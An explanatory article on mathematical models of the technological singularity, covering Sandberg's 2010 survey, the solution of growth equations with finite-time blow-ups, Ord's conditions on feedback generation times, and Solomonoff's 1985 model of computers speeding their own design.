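# Mathematical models of the technological singularity in Anders Sandberg's 2010 survey

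## What the 2010 survey collected and why

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period when technology advances so fast, or the minds behind it become so capable, that human life as people know it could not continue. Most writers on the subject have argued in words, but a smaller number have written equations for computers that help design their successors, economies in which a larger population produces more ideas, or the growth of world population over thousands of years. Some of these equations describe steady growth. Others have a mathematical singularity, meaning that the growing quantity passes every finite level before a definite date.

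*An overview of models of technological singularity*, a short 2010 paper by Anders Sandberg, collects about twenty models of the singularity. Sandberg worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. He presented the survey at AGI-10, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) held in Lugano, Switzerland, from 5 to 8 March 2010. His talk opened the final workshop, which was on roadmaps to such AI and its future. The day before, Marcus Hutter had read out a paper by Ray Solomonoff, whose 1985 model of AI progress is included in the survey.

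Sandberg's *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (2011) condenses the survey for a book chapter. It covers nine kinds of model and has only two sentences on fits to historical data, whose usefulness he thought debatable. Max More and Natasha Vita-More reprinted the survey, as Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2013), on pages 376 to 394 of their anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*.

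### The ideas behind the word

Sandberg began with two quotations. One is from *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote after his friend's death. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technical change, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which familiar human affairs could not continue. This one sentence is the only evidence for von Neumann's view. It appears in a passage about his conversation and character, which gives no date and doesn't show whether the word "singularity" was his or Ulam's.

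The other quotation is from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Sandberg's quotation ends with Good's remark that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted more of the passage, including Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Nobody built such a machine in the twentieth century, though Good had thought it more probable than not that somebody would.

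Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote that essay for a NASA symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that once such intelligence drove progress, it would create even more intelligent entities in even less time. Past that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He distinguished this from von Neumann's idea, which he took to be about ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity, and thought that without them people would just have more technical riches than they could absorb.

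### Nine meanings

The founding texts describe different events, and none of them contains an equation for the singularity or the intelligence explosion itself. Later writers added other definitions. *The Singularity*, an earlier web page by Sandberg on the Transhuman Page, includes one in which change becomes too fast for people today to imagine, and another in which the singularity is the moment when technology develops fastest, after which development presumably slows.

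By 2010 some critics wanted to drop the word "singularity". Others assumed that a technological singularity must involve something becoming infinite, and since nothing real does, they felt free to ignore the subject. Sandberg thought this was a misunderstanding and listed the term's meanings, each with a letter, to correct it. He then sorted the models under eighteen headings and marked each heading with the letters of the meanings it involved. The last column of the table gives the counts.

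| Letter | Meaning | A proponent | Headings with this letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster | Ray Kurzweil | 14 |
| B | Self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of better tools | Gary Flake | 6 |
| C | Intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter still | I. J. Good | 0 |
| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | 1 |
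| E | Prediction horizon: nobody can foresee what comes after | Vernor Vinge | 1 |
| F | Phase transition: a shift to a new form of organisation | Valentin Turchin | 7 |
| G | Complexity disaster: growing interconnection pays off, then brings a crisis | Didier Sornette | 3 |
| H | Inflexion point: growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down | Theodore Modis | 3 |
| I | Infinite progress: some rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | Few, if any; perhaps Frank Tipler | 5 |

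The counts are lopsided. Nearly every model concerns accelerating change, and not one heading carries the letter for Good's intelligence explosion, although Good's argument is one of the two with which the paper begins. Five headings carry the letter for infinite progress, which Sandberg believed almost nobody expects. The letter there describes how an equation behaves, and plenty of people have written down an equation with a blow-up in it without believing in the infinity. (Tipler, the possible exception, had in mind an infinite amount of information at the end of a collapsing universe.)

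Sandberg saw three main clusters in the list: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He took the grouping from earlier writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the table lists under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky rightly objected to mixing the three, because they support each other in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to make predictions about 2099 is assuming that superhuman minds will neither speed up the trend nor make the future unpredictable. Yudkowsky was more critical of defining the singularity as the inflexion point, the moment of fastest progress. He thought this only named a date, without offering an argument or drawing any consequences.

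Two further distinctions apply to all nine meanings. A singularity might be local, with one system or small group pulling ahead, or it might involve the whole economy. "Fast" might refer to the speed of computers, of hardware development, of human lives or of history. Sandberg concentrated on growth because most of the meanings involve some kind of growth, and it is the part that people can express mathematically.

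### Rates, feedback and returns

Most of the models are rate equations, which give the speed at which a quantity changes, often in terms of how much of it there already is. In the examples below, X is the level of something (knowledge, output, computing power) and X′ is the amount X gains per year. All three quantities start at 100 and initially gain 10 a year.

| Year | Linear: X′ = 10 | Exponential: X′ = 0.1X | Hyperbolic: X′ = 0.001X² |
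|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110.5 | 111.1 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 200 |
| 7.5 | 175 | 212 | 400 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 199 | 269 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 272 | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, whatever the current level. Exponential growth has feedback, so the gain is proportional to the level. This is written X′ = gX, where g is the percentage growth rate, and it gives a fixed doubling time. At 10% a year, compounded continuously, X doubles about every 6.9 years, whether it is going from 100 to 200 or from a million to two million.

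The hyperbolic column has stronger feedback. Its first doubling takes 5 years, the next takes 2.5, the one after that 1.25, and all of the infinitely many doublings fit inside 10 years. This is called a finite-time singularity, or blow-up. After one year the hyperbolic and exponential columns differ by only about half a per cent, which ordinary measurement error could hide, so someone with only the early data would have a hard time telling whether the quantity was heading for a blow-up.

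The two columns differ in their returns. A process has increasing returns if doubling the input more than doubles the output. Doubling X doubles the gain in the exponential case and quadruples it in the hyperbolic case. Both belong to the family X′ = gXᵠ, where the returns exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly the present level speeds further growth. The exponent is 1 in the exponential column and 2 in the hyperbolic one, but it can also take values in between. With φ = 1.1, doubling X multiplies the gain by about 2.14, so the percentage growth rate rises by only about 7% with each doubling, yet the curve still blows up in finite time.

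Super-exponential growth eventually outpaces every exponential, but it need not become infinite by any finite date. Kurzweil's preferred curve, the double exponential, has a percentage growth rate that itself rises exponentially, yet its value is finite on every date.

### A singularity with no acceleration

The survey includes a model that Sandberg called linear takeover and credited to Yudkowsky. In it, human intelligence stays constant at X, while machine intelligence starts at a low level a and grows by a fixed amount b each year, so Y = a + bt. Machine intelligence passes the human level at t = (X − a)/b and keeps growing at the same rate.

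Suppose all people fall between 90 and 110 on some scale, and machines start at 0 and gain 2 points a year. For forty-five years, every machine is below every person. Ten years later, the machines have passed everyone. This might look like a sudden leap to people living through it, even though the machines improved at a constant rate.

Sandberg also argued that it would look like a leap because people notice small differences between minds near their own level but hardly notice differences far below it. A footnote repeats Vinge's joke that computers will one day be as smart as humans, "but only briefly". In Sandberg's model, the machine's apparent intelligence grows as e^(a + bt). (He called this function concave, but it is convex, as his argument requires.) If apparent intelligence grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 10 points on the scale above, a machine at 50 seems less than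 1% as intelligent as a machine at 100.

The crossing would surprise only observers who could not measure Y directly. Anyone who could would see a straight line and could work out the crossing date decades ahead, but such a measurement may not exist. The model puts human and machine intelligence on one scale and assumes that the line does not bend as it nears the human range, and Sandberg gave no estimates of a or b. Still, the model is enough to answer the critics who rejected the singularity as unphysical, because it describes a singularity that would change the world a great deal without anything accelerating or becoming infinite.

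### Formal models and historical fits

Linear takeover is one of thirteen headings for formal models, in which someone states an assumption about how a system works and derives what follows. The other five cover empirical estimates, for which researchers collected figures or dates from the past, sometimes going back to fossils and the early universe, and asked whether the rate of change was rising exponentially or faster. The economist Michael Kremer appears in both parts because he derived a prediction from a model and checked it against population history.

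Estimating the singularity from historical data assumes that it grows out of some large process already under way. Sandberg therefore thought that such data probably could not provide evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. A machine that designs better machines would be a new cause, and medieval population figures can't show how strong it would be.

Following the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, Sandberg warned against taking formal models too literally. He wrote that they are useful because "they force us to show our assumptions", and that their predictions may matter less than seeing how the outcome changes when an assumption changes. In the table of three growth curves, for example, changing the power of X from 1 to 2 hardly alters the value in year 1 but introduces a blow-up in year 10.

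Sandberg also defended models that contain infinities. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both have mathematical singularities, and physicists still use them, treating the infinities as a sign that the theory has reached its limits. He argued that a growth model should likewise be judged by how well it fits the past and present. This seems a sound defence of the models, but it gives less support to the dates they predict, because the equations are least reliable near the infinity that sets the date. In response to the charge that all such models assume technology follows a fixed course, he pointed out that nobody accuses population models of biological determinism for leaving out individual lives.

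### What Sandberg concluded

Sandberg's most solid finding, in his view, was that even small increasing returns in a growth model can produce radical growth, whether the model describes an economy, information or the size of a system, so anyone watching for accelerating change should look for feedback loops with increasing returns. The finding is hard to dispute as a statement about equations, and the φ = 1.1 case above illustrates it. Sandberg called the match with reality "the real issue", and it is still unclear whether any real process has such returns and keeps them for long enough to matter.

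Counting the models in the 2010 survey that produce a singularity doesn't show how likely one is. Sandberg warned that people who believe in a singularity are more likely to fit models that have one. He also noticed that economists often choose their equations to rule out explosive growth.

Sandberg also thought extremely rapid growth likely if what he called mental capital, meaning minds able to do skilled work, becomes fairly cheap to copy, as AI systems or brain emulations (working simulations of particular human brains) might be. A human worker takes some twenty years to raise and train, while a factory can produce machines to meet demand. This argument does not depend on increasing returns, provided the copies are cheap and can do a skilled person's job without the person. He therefore suggested treating progress towards AI or brain emulation as evidence for or against a singularity.

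Sandberg ended the survey by noting a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur, which is consistent with the zero in the table. He thought this was perhaps the most important problem in the field and also the hardest, because a model would require some understanding of superhuman minds, or at least a way to put bounds on what they could do. His 2011 abstract omits the remark. The survey does contain equations for computers that speed up computer design, and Sandberg described the passage from Vinge behind some of them as a restatement of Good. One could therefore count them as models of an intelligence explosion, although speeding up design work is a narrower idea than a mind that can invent a smarter mind.

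Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quoted Sandberg's remark and took the missing model as his subject. He asked what a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve that intelligence, and illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each fission there led on average to 1.0006 further fissions, a number physicists call k. With k above 1, the reaction grew, but it doubled only every two minutes because a few of the neutrons were delayed. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on two separate quantities, the strength of the feedback loop and its generation time, which is how long each cycle takes.

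Nobody knew either number for self-improving AI. Yudkowsky considered a pessimistic case in which each further gain in ability might take exponentially more work, so that improvement grows as the logarithm of effort. In that case, 1,000 units of work produce about 6.91 units of improvement, and adding those back into the effort raises the total to only 6.915, so there is no explosion. At the other extreme, an AI that could rewrite its own software or acquire more hardware might gain large returns quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. In his paper, Yudkowsky sets out the evidence for different views of the returns and leaves the value of k open.

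Researchers have since begun to fill the gap. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives conditions under which a feedback loop with separate steps, such as one AI system building the next, can reach infinity by a finite date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds chance to a hyperbolic model of AI research that automates itself, to examine how uncertain a blow-up date would be. In models of this kind, the outcome depends on how strongly and how soon each gain contributes to the next.

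## When a growth equation reaches infinity at a finite date

The equation X′ = gXᵠ is simple enough to solve by hand. Dividing both sides by Xᵠ puts the level on one side and leaves only time on the other. Adding up the changes from a starting level X₀ then gives, for any φ other than 1:

X(t) = [X₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)gt]^(1/(1−φ))

If φ is below 1, the bracket grows by the same amount every year and the exponent outside it is positive, so X eventually grows as a power of time, such as t² when φ = 0.5 or t¹⁰ when φ = 0.9. X never stops growing, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. If φ is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, and integrating the equation gives the exponential X₀e^(gt) instead.

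If φ is above 1, the bracket shrinks by the same amount every year and the power outside it is negative. X becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at:

t* = X₀^(1−φ) / (g(φ−1))

X initially grows at the percentage rate r = gX₀^(φ−1), and substituting r simplifies this formula to t* = 1/(r(φ−1)). The blow-up date therefore depends only on the initial growth rate and φ. In the hyperbolic column of the earlier table, r is 0.1 and φ is 2, so the blow-up occurs in year 10.

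### Three exponents that look alike

Suppose that X starts at 1 and g is 0.02 a year, so growth begins at 2% whatever the exponent.

| Year | φ = 0.9 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 100 | 6.19 | 7.39 | 9.31 |
| 250 | 57.7 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 400 | 357 | 2,981 | 9.8 million |
| 450 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 500 | 1,024 | 22,026 | no finite value |

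After fifty years, neighbouring columns differ by only about 5%, and the quantities are growing at 1.8%, 2% and 2.2% a year. Noisy data could easily hide differences this small, even though the first growth rate is falling, the second will stay constant forever, and the third is rising so that the quantity becomes infinite in year 500.

The date is very sensitive to the exponent. With φ = 1.05, the blow-up moves to year 1000, and with φ = 1.2 it moves to year 250. An estimate of φ = 1.1, give or take 0.1, would therefore allow a blow-up in 250 years or none at all. Sandberg's finding that small increasing returns can produce radical growth holds here, but the growth takes a long time to become radical. With φ = 1.1, the growth rate takes 250 years to rise from 2% to 4%.

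The date also depends on the starting level, which is why Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, described such singularities as "movable". If X had started at 2 in the right-hand column, it would reach infinity in year 467.

### An economy that stays exponential

An economy can reinvest everything it makes and still have no blow-up. The survey's example is the input-output model of the economist Wassily Leontief. In this model, X(t) lists the output of every sector in year t. A table of numbers A (a matrix) records how much each sector must buy from the others to make one unit of its own product, and a matrix B records the equipment and buildings it needs for each unit of output. Households get what remains:

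Y(t) = X(t) − AX(t) − B[X(t+1) − X(t)]

This is output, minus the materials used up, minus the investment needed for next year's expansion. If households take nothing, Y is zero and the equation becomes X(t+1) = B⁻¹(1 − A + B)X(t), where 1 stands for the identity matrix. (Sandberg printed 1 − A − B, which is a slip in the sign.)

Suppose an economy has one sector, which uses up 0.4 units of its own product for each unit it makes and needs 6 units of equipment per unit of yearly output. An output of 100 leaves 60 after materials, and using those 60 as equipment adds 10 to next year's output, so the economy grows by 10% a year. If households take a fixed 30 units each year, output grows by only 5 in the first year, but the 30 units become a smaller share of output as it rises, and the growth rate approaches 10%. With many sectors, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix sets the long-run growth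 factor, and the mix of products settles into fixed proportions.

Because the model is linear, doubling every sector doubles the surplus and therefore what the economy adds, so φ is 1. For the economy to grow faster than any exponential, the numbers in A or B would have to fall as it grew, for example because a larger economy had found ways to use less equipment.

### The test for any growth equation

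A power of X is a convenient choice, but nobody has shown that real progress must follow one. In August 2026, Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which examines the general equation X′ = f(X), where f can be any rule that gives the speed of growth from the present level of X.

When X grows at speed f(X), it takes time dX/f(X) to increase by a small amount dX. The time it takes to grow from X₀ to infinity is therefore the integral of 1/f(X) from X₀ to infinity. If that integral is finite, X reaches infinity after exactly that much time; otherwise, X remains finite at every date. The speed f must also be positive at every level from X₀ upward, because X would stop growing at any level where f was zero.

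For the power law, the integral is finite only when φ is above 1, and it then equals the date t* given earlier. With φ = 1.1 and 2% initial growth, for example, the first doubling takes 33.5 years and each later one takes 93.3% as long as the one before. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, their total is finite, in this case 500 years. With φ = 1, every doubling takes 34.7 years, so the total is infinite.

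Doubling times can also shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. The usual example is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which eventually passes every number. The growth equation X′ = (1 + log X)X, where log is the natural logarithm, behaves this way. Substituting u = log X gives u′ = 1 + u. If X starts at 1, u starts at 0, and the solution is u = eᵗ − 1, so X = exp(eᵗ − 1), which is double exponential growth. The nth doubling takes roughly 1/n units of time when n is large, so infinitely many doublings cannot fit into a finite period.

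Squaring the logarithm makes X reach infinity at a finite time. Setting u = log X turns the equation X′ = (1 + log²X)X into u′ = 1 + u², which has the solution u = tan t, so X = exp(tan t). Both tan t and X go to infinity as t approaches π/2, or about 1.571. The doubling times now shrink like 1/n², so their sum is finite. Both equations come from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who found them while modelling computers that help design computers.

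| t | exp(eᵗ − 1) | exp(tan t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 5.57 | 4.75 |
| 1.5 | 32.5 | 1.33 million |
| 1.571 | 45 | no finite value |
| 3 | 194 million | no finite value |

The quantity that reaches infinity is smaller than the other one until t is about 1.12, more than two-thirds of the way to that point.

A narrow range of equations gives growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't blow up, meaning it never reaches infinity at a finite date. X′ = X log X gives a double exponential, X′ = X log X log(log X) gives a triple exponential, and each further logarithm adds another exponential. Any of these equations would blow up if its last factor were raised to a power even slightly above 1. Their right-hand sides all grow more slowly than X^1.001 once X is large enough, so models that use only powers of X leave them out. In those models, any growth faster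 than exponential blows up.

Ord gave one reason why a real process might fall in the zone. If X is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log X because they learn a little from each other, total progress is proportional to X log X. He admitted that the zone is narrow. If the researchers also duplicate some of each other's work, so that total progress is proportional to (X log X)^0.99, growth eventually falls behind every exponential.

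Blow-ups also differ in shape. If X′ = e^X and X starts at zero, then X = −log(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. X would look unremarkable until just before then, since it is only 13.8 at t = 0.999999.

### Whether an infinity rules a model out

Some economists take a blow-up as proof that an equation is wrong. Hakenes and Irmen (2005), in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge* (published in *Economic Theory* in 2007), formally required that a growth equation have no blow-up. They agreed with the growth economist Robert Solow that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, which excludes every φ above 1. They also required that knowledge, traced back in time, fall towards zero without reaching it on any particular date.

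This excludes every φ below 1. In the example with φ = 0.9, going back in time, X falls to zero in year −500, a mirror image of the blow-up in year 500 with φ = 1.1. The equation then doesn't explain why knowledge started growing, because X could also stay at zero forever, or for any length of time before it starts to grow.

That leaves φ = 1, but a real process has no obvious reason to have exactly that value. Even φ = 1 fails if the number of researchers grows at a steady rate. If g is 0.02 today and rises in proportion to a workforce that grows by 1% a year, then going back in time, the workforce shrinks towards zero but knowledge never falls below 13.5% of its present level. In their words, "knowledge was around before man". With a growing population and φ below 1, the equation behaves well in both directions only if knowledge starts at one exact level. Letting income determine population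 growth didn't help much, because good behaviour still required special values.

Hakenes and Irmen concluded that growth equations that behave well in the future tend to behave badly in the past, and vice versa. This result is often useful to people who want to rule out explosive growth, but it counts equally against the models with diminishing returns that they might prefer. Hakenes and Irmen suggested that economists might try adding randomness, changing the equation, or replacing continuous time with discrete steps.

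Sandberg judged growth models by their fit to the past and present, and rejected the assumption that a highly simplified model must always hold. He quoted Johansen and Sornette, who called singularities "mathematical idealisations" that do not occur in reality but signal a change of regime, as when a material changes phase. In *The singularity as a phase transition*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) agreed and concluded that detecting a hyperbolic trend is evidence that it will break, because it can't continue past a known date. They thought Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had dismissed such scenarios only because those two took the infinity literally.

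Sandberg and the physicists seem right on this point. We would have to reject nearly every growth model, including the exponential, if models had to be accurate from the infinite past to the infinite future. The predicted dates are less secure. Suppose that growth with φ = 1.1 follows the equation perfectly until X reaches 1,024 and then hits a hard limit. The equation predicted a blow-up in year 500, but growth stops in year 250. With a limit of ten billion, it stops in year 450. Something else must take over by the blow-up date at the latest, and it can do so much earlier. In the population data that Johansen and Sornette fitted, growth had peaked about eighty years before the date they predicted.

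A model that fails early can still be valuable. Ord pointed out that a hyperbola might fit for only a short time but over an enormous range of levels. In the example with a limit of ten billion, the equation correctly describes ten orders of magnitude of growth, whereas an exponential with the same starting rate would have predicted a level of only 8,103 when the limit was reached.

The computer scientist Ed Felten was more sceptical. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for a literal singularity in machine intelligence, and that almost nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially. He added, correctly, that super-exponential growth need not lead to a singularity, as X′ = X log X shows. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed the claim about society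 in a comment, noting that the growth rate of world population had risen from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but thought it more useful to ask whether there is still room for growth of 10% or 100% a year, which most people would count as a singularity even if nothing became infinite.

Whether infinity is impossible also depends on what X measures. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month. At first it attempts ten tasks for every failure. The figure rises to 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and is infinite after ten, because the system has stopped failing. Tasks per failure grow hyperbolically, following X′ = 0.01X², while the success rate rises in a straight line to 100%. Ord made the point with a similar measure, the mean time between failures, and compared it to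 a singularity in physics that disappears when the coordinates are changed. He warned that the research group METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of task that AI systems can complete, could go to infinity in this way without the systems becoming as capable as people at everything.

Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't remove a blow-up, because the logarithm of X grows without limit whenever X does. The same is true of any change of scale that leaves the values unbounded. But whether progress counts as super-exponential often depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially.

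### Feedback that takes time

Apart from Leontief's model, the equations so far let every gain speed up growth immediately, but real feedback has a delay. When a microphone picks up sound from a speaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound has to cross the room before it is amplified again. When an AI system helps build its successor, the delay may be months, because the new system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can contribute. Ord asked what happens to blow-ups when growth comes in steps like these.

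If each round adds f(X) to the level X, the level stays finite after any finite number of rounds, whatever f is, because finitely many finite additions have a finite total. For example, if each round adds X² and X starts at 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is double exponential, but it has no blow-up. The continuous equation X′ = X², starting from the same level, reaches infinity at t = 1, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

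The number of rounds is not the same as time, however, and the rounds may get shorter. Write Tₙ for the generation time of the nth round. Ord proved that X reaches infinity on a finite date if and only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. He called this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
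- The gains made in the rounds add up to more than any finite number. He called this the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so X is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, X stays below a fixed level even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, all the rounds finish by a finite date, and X passes every level before that date.

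One of Ord's examples meets both conditions with very weak growth. The nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to X. The gains get smaller each time, but their total is infinite. All the rounds together take about 100.6 units of time, and at that moment X is infinite.

In his other example, X grows extremely fast but stays finite on every date. The nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies X by 2 to the power X. Starting from 1, X goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth round produces a number with 620 digits. But the round times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, have no finite total, so only finitely many rounds happen before any given date. If the nth round took 1/n^1.01 units instead, the total would be finite and X would reach infinity at a finite date.

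The examples show that gains of any size cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. A blow-up needs a curve that becomes infinitely steep. When growth happens in separate steps, the curve can do this by a finite date only if the steps keep getting shorter, though the gain per step doesn't have to increase.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If each round of the earlier process that adds X² takes one year, X grows from 1,806 to 3,263,442 in the fifth year, an average doubling time of about 34 days. The next year it is about 17 days. The doubling time approaches zero, which in a continuous model might suggest a coming blow-up, but a blow-up is impossible with a generation time of one year.

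Progress may not divide neatly into rounds, because many projects overlap and finish at different times. Ord also considered a smooth version, X′(t) = f(X(t − T)), in which current growth depends on the level a time T ago. With a fixed delay there is still no blow-up. Growth over the next period of length T depends only on levels that X has already reached, which are finite, so X is still finite at the end of the period, and the same argument applies to each later period. The result therefore depends on the delay and does not require separate rounds. It also applies outside AI. For example, a hyperbolic equation for population, taken literally, requires people to reproduce faster and faster without limit as the date approaches, which is impossible because children take years to grow up.

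### What a floor on generation time does

Ord thought it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops in AI research are slow. It might take decades to develop a successor to the lithography machines that print today's chips, and months to develop a better way of training models. Others are fast. An AI agent, for example, can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. But the fast loops improve only a small part of the system, and Ord expected their gains to run out if the rest stayed the same.

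A minimum length for each round of growth can keep X finite. Suppose each round raises X by 10%, the first round takes a year, and every later round is 10% shorter than the one before. The rounds add up to exactly ten years, so X becomes infinite at the end of that time. If no round can be shorter than a month, the process reaches that minimum after 24 rounds, when a little over nine years have passed and X is about 10 times its starting level. X then grows by 10% a month, and after ten years it is about 23 times its starting level.

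The floor turns the blow-up into steep exponential growth. X now triples every year, compared with 10% growth at first. Ord sketched the full course of an intelligence explosion along these lines. Progress starts out exponential at human speed and becomes super-exponential while automation shortens the generation time. Once the generation time stops falling, progress becomes exponential again, but much faster, and it levels off when the systems approach a limit on their ability. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, a floor would leave only linear growth.

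Ord does not think his argument makes rapid progress safe. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would still get a decade of progress every year. His argument is about which growth curves are possible, and it makes double exponentials and similar curves much more likely than they appear in continuous models, where they arise only under a narrow range of conditions. If generation time has a minimum, growth follows one of these curves whenever each round adds more than in proportion to the current level, until some other limit intervenes.

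### Why data cannot settle the matter

Both the integral test and Ord's two conditions depend on what happens all the way to infinity, which nobody can measure. Suppose a researcher has perfect data on the process with φ = 1.1 for its first 250 years, during which X has risen from 1 to 1,024 and its growth rate from 2% to 4%. Those data are consistent both with X becoming infinite in another 250 years, if the growth rate keeps rising in the same way, and with exponential growth and no blow-up, if the rate stays at 4% from then on.

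Conversely, a process with φ = 0.9 up to the present could speed up at some higher level and reach infinity at a finite date. Researchers can use the data to decide whether this will happen only if they assume a functional form, such as a power law with a constant φ, and their answer then depends mostly on that assumption.

A rising growth rate does not guarantee that a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date either. Ord gave the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is super-exponential but finite on every date. Someone who knew only the power-law models would mistake this for hyperbolic growth.

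Nagy and colleagues analysed six long-run trends in information storage, data transmission and computing speed, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. They could reject exponential growth in all six, and a hyperbola fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential more often than not. This is fair evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially, but a slightly better fit to past data can't show that the hyperbola will hold at levels the technology hasn't reached. They expected it to break down before reaching infinity, perhaps because of physical limits or the rising cost of chip factories.

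Ord still considered an estimate of φ above 1 over some range to be weak evidence for a blow-up, and an estimate below 1 to be weak evidence against one. He also wanted to know whether φ is rising or falling, and how far and how fast the generation time can fall. AI companies could report the generation time directly, and he suggested that governments might require them to, especially for the main stages of training a new model.

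## Equations for computers that speed up their own design

Engineers use computers to design computers, so a faster machine may bring the next improvement sooner. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the machine learning theorist Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into two equations. He considered the period after a machine could solve problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Training the first such machine would cost a great deal, but copying its memory into a second would cost very little. Anyone who could pay for the hardware could then add the equivalent of more computer scientists.

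He wrote C for the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with C = 1 for the people alone. He wrote x for the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R for the rate of spending on AI hardware. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. His equations are:

C′ = Rx

(log x)′ = AC

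In Solomonoff's first equation, the research community grows by the amount of computing the money buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers working on it. The price of computing was halving about every four years in 1985, so Solomonoff set the constant A to (log 2)/4, or about 0.1733. A community twice as large would halve the price every two years.

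The second equation can also be written x′ = ACx. Dividing the first equation by it cancels x and leaves dC/dx = R/(AC), so AC dC = R dx. Adding up both sides from the starting values gives A(C² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1). Putting this back into C′ = Rx gives one equation for the community:

C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

Once C is large, the C² term dominates and the returns exponent φ is 2. The community therefore reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R.

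Solomonoff printed the dates as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, and Sandberg copied them into the survey. An exact solution gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38, but differences of about a tenth of a year don't affect Solomonoff's argument. (With a = A/2 and k = √(R/a − 1), the time is arctan(k)/(ak). If R is below a, k becomes √(1 − R/a) and the inverse hyperbolic tangent replaces the arctangent.) Solomonoff didn't describe his method, but solving the equation numerically in small steps would make the dates slightly late, because each step underestimates the accelerating growth.

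Money has surprisingly little effect on the date of the blow-up. Cutting R from 0.01 to 0.001 postpones it by 12.5 years, to year 33.9, and the delay for each further tenfold cut approaches 13.3 years. A project with less money has to wait for computing prices to fall, and human researchers working at their old pace take 13.3 years to make computing ten times cheaper.

### Solomonoff's eleven years

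Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about 100 million dollars by 2025. Somebody spending ten million dollars a year from that point would have R = 0.1 and reach the infinity about eleven years later, if the necessary software existed. He was much less sure about the software, and thought a general theory of problem solving might take from 1 to 50 years.

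| Year (R = 0.1) | Community C | Computing per dollar x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 |
| 10.88 | 100 | 8,700 |
| 10.99 | 1,000 | 866,000 |
| 11.00 | no finite value | no finite value |

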